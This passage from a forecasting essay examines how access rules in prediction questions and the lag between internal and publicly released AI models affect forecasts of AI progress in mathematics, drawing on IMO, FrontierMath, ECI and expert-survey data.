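|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, Manifold | None | 45% | 93% |
| Model published before the contest, Manifold | Released, or described in detail in a paper | 12% | 6% in August |
| Model publicly accessible before the contest, Manifold | Outsiders able to run it | Not known | Resolved No, 29 July |
| Publicly available language model, Metaculus | Public able to use it | Median of 1 December 2025 | Median of 7 July 2026 |
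| Open-source AI, Metaculus | Open-source | Median of 7 April 2026 | Median of 15 August 2026 |

### An access rule in the choice of judge

Some questions about "any AI" had an access condition that was easy to miss. The betting site Polymarket ran one for 2025, preserved in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. It resolved Yes only if the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize showed that an AI had won. The Grand Challenge accepts only open-source systems. The AIMO Prize pays its smaller progress prizes only to teams that publish their code, data and model parameters, and its $5 million grand prize is for a gold-level model in a competition the AIMO Prize has approved. OpenAI and Google had entered neither contest, so their golds did not count. People traded about $1 million on the question, and the last trades priced Yes at a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

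Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the same two organisations, and in spring 2025 a Yes contract cost about 30 cents. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and one guessed that the lower-priced markets were about open-source AI. Because the two prices were for different questions, averaging them would not have given a sound estimate of AI's mathematical ability.

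A private bet shows the effect of the open-source condition. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes terms similar to those of the Metaculus open-source question, but without that condition. OpenAI's announcement seemed to win the bet on 19 July 2025, when Metaculus forecasters still expected to wait until August 2026 for their question to resolve.

The answer to the open-source question also depends on when a model has to be open, and two readings give answers almost eight months apart. The bettor quotes a Metaculus rule that the AI must take the most recent olympiad. Under that rule alone, DeepSeekMath-V2 would qualify on 27 November 2025, because the 2025 paper was still the latest. If the model must also be public before the contest begins, as in the Grand Challenge, DeepSeekMath-V2 came too late. The next good candidate is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a month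 before the 2026 contest and which reached gold level only in an outside scaffold.

### The FrontierMath forecast for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest shows how an unreleased model can change a forecast even if it hardly affects the result. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question concerned the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025. When the survey opened, the best known score was 2%. After OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, the organisers raised the baseline they showed participants to 24%.

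The median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but this accuracy was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3's announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. Respondents' stated uncertainty was more reasonable, with 76.5% of their 80% intervals for FrontierMath containing the result.

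The best FrontierMath score listed for a released model was 2% for both groups, but the announcement of o3, which the public could not use until April 2025, raised the median forecast by roughly 40 points. On Metaculus' version of the question, the forecast fell from 65.7% in February 2025 to 42.4% at the last estimate, though at most 22 people took part. The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey had also expected a score clearly above 50%, and attributed part of the error to reading too much into o3.

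An unreleased model's score would have counted, because the survey's rules did not require the model to be on sale. The rules, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, admitted any AI system that worked within realistic limits and had no unfair advantage over people. The system could use tools and scaffolds, but it could not cost more than paying a person to do the same task equally well, or submit several answers and have the grader choose the right one. If training on the problems had raised a score substantially, the organisers would adjust or disqualify it.

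The organisers' treatment of o3 confirms this reading. They listed its FrontierMath score while the model was still internal, and their only doubt about the figure concerned cost. OpenAI had reported 25.2%, and the 24% was the organisers' estimate of what o3 would score within the cost limit. They rejected its score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts, not because o3 was unreleased.

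In practice, the final figure came from Epoch AI's own tests, so an internal model that nobody had submitted or announced could not affect it. A rule limited to released models might well have produced the same 40.7%, but it would have given respondents a very different starting point, because the baseline would have stayed at 2% until the survey closed.

### Choices for a question writer

A forecast question about public access has to define who counts as the public. If outside testers count, as they do under Lovre's rule, Claude Mythos Preview could count from April 2026, when selected partners got it. If any paying customer must be able to use the model, the date is June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class. A question with a deadline of 1 May could therefore resolve either way for the same model. The simplest remedy is to ask about each group separately. The International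 Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence already distinguishes between open-weight models, closed models with public access, and models with restricted or no access in its rules for AI entrants (IOAI, 2026). Each organisation may enter at most three models, only one of which may be internal.

Limits on computation can exclude a result that an access rule would accept. NVIDIA's Nemotron system used about 4,800 GPU-hours to win gold at the 2026 olympiad, which would cost about $9,600 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. A person paid $200 an hour for the nine hours of the contest would cost $1,800, so AI Digest's cost rule would disqualify the system. A time limit is much weaker, because a developer can run thousands of agents at once and still finish on time. Christiano partly anticipated this by saying he would assume a company had exceeded the limit if it did not disclose its running time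 and its design seemed to benefit from a very large computing budget.

The choice of tester can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3-mini was almost three times Epoch AI's. Traders on Manifold's FrontierMath question recalled that an earlier version had resolved as "above 30%" based on OpenAI's score. One of them thought companies' own scores should be ignored because companies have every reason to inflate them. Another replied that a model with a better scaffold and more computation is still a real AI system. A forecast question can reasonably use either kind of score, as long as the baseline and the result come from the same tester. In the AI Digest survey, the 24% baseline came from OpenAI's test and the 40.7% result from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's own best result for o3 was 18.7%, so the year's gain was 22 points using only Epoch AI's scores, but less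 than 17 using OpenAI's baseline.

A deadline can apply to the result, its announcement or the model's release. OpenAI announced Astra's ten proofs on 1 August 2026 but did not release the model until September. A question about whether an AI would produce such proofs by 31 August therefore resolves Yes, but one about whether the public would have the model by then resolves No. Reporting deadlines also differ among questions that don't mention access. One of Manifold's olympiad questions accepted only results reported by 20 August 2025, which included OpenAI's and Google's but excluded DeepSeekMath-V2's. Christiano would have raised his probability only from 8% to 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 paper until the end of the year. He thought the chance would be far higher if they could attempt any past olympiad at any time.

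A model that attempts an old contest paper may have trained on the solutions, and question writers guard against this in different ways. Christiano required the system to exist before the contest. Manifold's *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?* accepted an existing paper if the developers said that it was not in the training data, or if outsiders found compelling evidence that it was not. In early December 2025, after DeepSeek published its result, the question's author, Jacob Pfau, said that it would very likely count unless DeepSeek had generated training problems from the 2025 paper. The market's probability was 91% that month. Under Christiano's rule, DeepSeek would also have had to show that it had finalized the system before July, which is hard to do for a model published in November.

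Publishing a model before anyone has seen the problems is the strictest proof that it was not exposed to them, but a question that requires this also excludes internal models. Lovre admitted that the question's condition about publicly accessible models was meant to keep information about the problems from reaching the AI. In hindsight, Lovre suggested asking whether the AI would write its solutions on 16 and 17 July, the day after each of the two papers. The 2026 olympiad was close to this, because companies had only a limited time after the exam to submit answers. A developer could therefore show that an internal model had not trained on the solutions without releasing it.

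## How do release lags distort forecasts drawn from public models?

Most forecasts of AI in mathematics start from the scores of released models, because outsiders can see little else. If developers always released models three months after finishing them, a chart of public scores would trail the internal chart by three months but show the same pace of progress. The public chart would misstate that pace only if the delay changed.

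Let I(t) be the ability of the best internal model at time t, P(t) the ability of the best released model, and L the lag between them:

P(t) = I(t − L)

If the release lag L is constant, public models reach each performance level L months after internal models, and both curves have the same slope. If L changes, the public slope equals the internal slope multiplied by 1 − dL/dt, where dL/dt is the number of months the lag grows each month.

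Suppose the lag grows steadily from two months to six over a year. Public models then go from matching what the developer had two months before the year began to matching what it had in month 6, so the public record shows eight months of progress in 12. The table applies this to an internal model that gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Lag over the year | Months of progress the public sees | Apparent gain |
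|---|---|---|
| Constant at any length | 12 | 14 points |
| Grows from 2 months to 6 | 8 | 9.3 points |
| Shrinks from 6 months to 2 | 16 | 18.7 points |

The larger error comes from extrapolating the trend in released models. If the lag stops growing at six months, released models gain 14 points the next year, so a forecast of 9.3 points is too low by four months of progress. Extrapolating from a period when the lag is shrinking eventually makes forecasts too high, because the lag cannot fall below zero and the extra gains from closing it must end.

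Public progress sped up from about 6 ECI points a year to 14 after the first reasoning models, and most of that acceleration was real rather than an effect of shrinking release lags. For internal progress to have stayed at 6 points a year, the lag would have had to fall by 1.3 months every month. Over the 21 months between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, that adds up to 28 months, and no known delay was even half as long. A more realistic case is a fall from seven months for GPT-4 to about one month for GPT-6 Astra, three and a half years later. That would have made public progress look about 14% faster than internal progress.

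### Why steady progress looks like jumps

The public's lag also grows between releases. If a developer holds each model for L months before release and releases one every T months, the public is L months behind just after a release, L + T months behind just before the next, and L + T/2 months behind on average.

Epoch AI's data list 13 models that set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every 53 days. The gaps between them ranged from 16 to 104 days. On a randomly chosen day, the latest record was on average 32 days old, longer than half the average gap (about 26 days) because more days fall within long gaps than short ones. At 14 points a year, those 32 days add about 1.2 points to public models' shortfall against internal ones.

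Release lags have a small effect on average, but they can badly distort a trend measured over a few months. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on 7 August 2025. By 17 November the record had risen by only 0.3 points, a pace of about 1 point a year, and a forecaster could easily have concluded that progress had stalled. Gemini 3 Pro came out the next day and GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. Between GPT-5's release and 11 December, the record rose at a pace of almost 15 points a year. Some of this unevenness must come from training, since a company's best internal model also improves in steps.

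Testing models after their release adds a further delay. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gives the top score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath as 18.8% on 21 December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro had been on sale for ten days by then, and it later scored 31%. Anyone who used 18.8% as a baseline that week started about 12 points too low.

Performance can also jump just after a forecast is made. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, registered her predictions for 2025 in a survey a week before OpenAI announced o3. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath, where o3 brought a sudden jump.

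### What experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month. Its 339 members include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The first survey, in mid-2025, asked for forecasts of the best score on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath at several dates. The best score was 19% when the organisers wrote the question. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then.

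Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, four and a half years before the experts' date. The release lag explains little of this error. The 19% and the 87% both came from released models, so a constant lag would have delayed both scores equally. Only a shrinking lag could have brought the date forward, and even a fall from seven months to zero would account for only seven of the 54 months.

The June 2026 correction to FrontierMath explains more of the panel's error, because it raised scores. But the panel had underestimated progress even before the correction. Its median forecast implied a gain of about 0.8 percentage points a month from April 2025 to the end of 2030. The best score rose by more than 2.6 points a month from April, reaching 40.7% by December 2025.

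The forecast may still be scored as an overestimate. If Epoch AI changes the problems, LEAP's rules call for testing models on the original version from April 2025. Many of those problems had errors, so even a perfect solver might score below 75%.

Other forecasters with the same public evidence came much closer. In July 2025, about 40 traders on Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave AI a roughly 57% chance of reaching 80% by the end of 2026. The traders and the experts disagreed about how fast public scores would rise, and a hidden internal lead cannot explain that disagreement. Experts with low forecasts often thought the fastest progress was over, while those with high forecasts pointed to reasoning models, which were new and still improving quickly.

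### The Millennium problem

LEAP's second survey asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

| By the end of | Bottom quarter of experts, at most | Median | Top quarter, at least | Top tenth, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
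| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. The release lag matters here because the experts based their forecasts on public models, but an internal model produced the solution.

If the median expert's 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2027 is spread evenly over the months, the chance of one by 8 September 2026 was roughly 4%. Assuming internal models are six months ahead of public ones adds six months of progress and raises that to nearly 7%. The correction is worthwhile, but a forecaster who made it would have been almost as surprised by the solution. One early solution also doesn't prove that 10% was a bad forecast, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

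In their written reasons, several experts with low forecasts cited Tier 4 of FrontierMath, where public models then solved under 10% of the problems. Many with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. He expected it to take "a year or year and a half". OpenAI published the solution 20 months after his statement. Still, a hint about unreleased work was a better guide in this case than the scores of released models. Other experts dismissed such hints because company leaders had made confident predictions that failed.

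Some experts gave low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Under those rules, nobody can collect the money for Navier–Stokes before September 2028.

The lag had a larger effect on LEAP's fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33%. OpenAI released that model on 11 December, while the survey was still open, and must have been testing it when the survey began. The median forecast for 2030 therefore matched the score of a model that already existed. That score is a little imprecise, because GPT-5.2 earned it by solving five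 of 15 problems.

### Forecasts made for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a new survey for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the survey's closing date as 25 January. The mathematics question was about the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by 31 December 2026. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* copied the question and its rules.

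In February, traders on Manifold put the chance of a score of 80% or more at 13%, and their median forecast was about 64%. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the problems in March, the median rose to about 68% and the chance of 80% or more rose to 16%. By mid-June, traders in a different Manifold market put that chance at 98.9%. The leading released models scored close to 90% in July, and OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

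The traders appear to have underestimated progress by at least 20 points, but much of that error may come from the change in the test, since the rules allow an updated version of comparable difficulty. In the extreme case, 90% on the corrected Tier 4 equals only about 56% on the old one, which is below the traders' median. The traders probably did underestimate progress somewhat. The release lag explains little of the error, because released models supplied both the baseline and the result.

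Cotra's forecasts for 2026 allow a comparison between mathematics and AI progress in general. In January the ECI record was 154, having risen by 15.5 points a year, and she expected it to reach 169 by the end of December. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, almost exactly on that path. She also expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 by the end of the year, and Claude Fable 5 passed that in June.

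In August she scored her predictions about specific tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and found mathematics "clearly well ahead" of her expectations and video and practical organising roughly on track. She had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad, which several systems did. She had given AI only a 20% chance of writing from scratch a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. She judged that this had happened in spirit, though readers objected that AI still explained its results too poorly to write the paper alone.

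A shorter release lag would have brought forward all of a new model's abilities, so it cannot by itself explain why mathematics was ahead of schedule while the general index was on schedule. The corrected answer key explains part of the FrontierMath result, but it does not explain the olympiad result or the new theorems. The most likely explanation is that AI improved faster in mathematics than in most other subjects.

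Internal models affected the timing of one of Cotra's judgements. When she reviewed her forecasts on 13 August, OpenAI had announced the ten results from its internal version of Astra but had not released the model. If she had counted only released models, she would have had a weaker case then for saying AI could do publishable research.

### The line that reached zero on 3 December

Extrapolating the open-weight lag can mislead forecasters in the same way. In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) draws a straight line through the data that reaches zero on that date.

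Dborin offered the forecast of parity by Christmas partly as a joke, then tested it by repeating the calculation for 18 benchmarks and averaging the gaps. The average stayed almost flat at just under five months. Most of the improvement came from coding, where the gap had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the gap on most other benchmarks had grown moderately. The same data could therefore support either a forecast of parity by Christmas or a forecast of no change.

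The line seemed accurate for a while. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Then the closed developers released better models. When GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the index in September, Kimi K3 was almost nine points behind, up from about five in July. At the current pace, nine points is about seven and a half months. On 3 December the leading models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both closed, and the best open-weight models were still months behind.

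Dborin's date for parity was sensitive to small errors in the measured gap, even if the gap was shrinking in a straight line. The forecast time to parity is the current gap divided by the rate at which it is shrinking, so an error in the current gap affects both numbers. In yaroslavvb's figures for the same index, the lag fell from 9.8 months in December 2024 to 3.4 in June 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in late March 2027, nearly four months after Dborin's date. If the June lag had been one month longer, the line would reach zero in late August 2027.

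Extended for another year, a straight line would also cross zero and put open-weight models several months ahead of closed ones. Open-weight developers catch up partly by copying methods and training on the outputs of released models, but neither can produce a model that matches the leader's on the day it is released. To close the gap completely, an open-weight developer has to make equal discoveries at the same time. A forecaster who expects the gap to shrink should use a curve that levels off above zero and estimate the probability of parity separately.

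On hard mathematics the line was never close, given Kimi K3's much longer lag on Tier 4.

### Estimating what internal models can do

The simplest way to estimate the internal frontier is to multiply an assumed release lag by the pace of progress and add the result to the best public score. Two past cases give a rough test of this method. In the first, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, when the best released model was o1, with an ECI of 142.7. The release came 117 days later. At 14 points a year, that lag adds 4.5 points, for an internal estimate of 147.2. The released o3 scored 147.1.

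Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, when the highest score by a public model was 156.2. The public got a model of that class 105 days later. From that lag, the method estimates a score of 160.2. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8).

These tests make the method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because nobody knew either lag until the model came out and the 14-point pace was fitted partly to these same models. A forecaster in December 2024 would have known only the older pace of about 6 points a year and would have estimated o3 at 144.6. The released models may also have differed from the internal versions.

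The same calculation applies to 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a score of 166. If the lag was 33 days, as it was for Astra itself, the best internal model would have scored about 167 on that date. The estimate rises to 170 with Mythos Preview's lag of 105 days, and to 174 with GPT-4's lag of seven months.

A single estimate should carry the uncertainty in both the lag and the pace. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is approximately:

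√[(pace × error in lag)² + (lag × error in pace)²]

If the lag is three months with a standard deviation of 1.5 months, and the pace is 14 points a year with a standard deviation of 3, the estimated gap is 3.5 points, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 6.6. Uncertainty about the lag accounts for more than four-fifths of the variance, so a developer that published the date its staff began using a model would help outsiders more than another year of benchmark data would. The internal model's estimated score is 169.5, with an interval from 165 to 174 if the error in Astra's own score is as large as Fable 5's.

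Announced results provide a check on these forecasts because they set a minimum for a company's internal ability. A company that proves a theorem with an internal model had at least that much ability by the date of the proof. A lack of announcements doesn't set a maximum, since the company may not have tried a problem or may not have announced the answer. The dates also need checking, because sources can disagree. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says OpenAI deployed its agents on 28 August, four days earlier than the date OpenAI gives.

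Announced results are harder to convert into ECI points. OpenAI's internal Navier–Stokes model solved 48% of a set of open problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 16%. Under the ECI formula, the size of the gap depends on how sharply scores on those problems rise with ability. The internal model was about 7.5 points ahead, or six months of progress, if scores rise as sharply as on ARC-AGI, and about 20 points ahead, or a year and a half, if they rise as gently as on WeirdML.

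Even the smaller figure is above the interval calculated from the assumed lag, so the internal lead in mathematics may have been larger than the general pace of progress suggests. But OpenAI chose the problems, so this is weaker evidence than a score on an independent test.

### When is the correction worth making?

The correction matters most for judging how much warning the public gets. OpenAI's internal model solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September 2026. Suppose the public gets an equally good model in March 2027, and an open-weight model follows seven and a half months later, the minimum lag measured for Kimi K3 on Tier 4. Anyone could then download an equally capable model in about October 2027. A university or government that started planning after the internal result would have more than 13 months to prepare, while one that waited for the public release would have seven and a half.

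That date is very uncertain. If the release lag is four to nine months and the open-weight lag is five to 11 months, a model with this ability would become downloadable between June 2027 and May 2028. Running such a model on a comparable problem would still take a lot of computing power.

The lag also means outsiders would notice a sudden acceleration late. If internal progress doubled to 28 points a year and the lag stayed at three months, the internal lead would grow from 3.5 points to seven before any released model showed a change. Outsiders would then need several more releases, at one every seven or eight weeks, to tell a new trend from an ordinary jump.

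A forecast for released models usually shouldn't be corrected for release lag. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, so at 14 points a year a released model should reach 180 in September 2027. Adding three months because companies hold models back would count the lag twice, since the rate of 14 points a year already comes from released models. A forecast for internal models does need the adjustment, and they should reach 180 about three months earlier, in June.

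The lag also matters little over long periods. Three months is a quarter of a one-year forecast but less than 2% of the time from LEAP's survey to 2040. The middle half of the experts put the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040 at between 30% and 81%, a disagreement far too wide for a few months' delay to affect.
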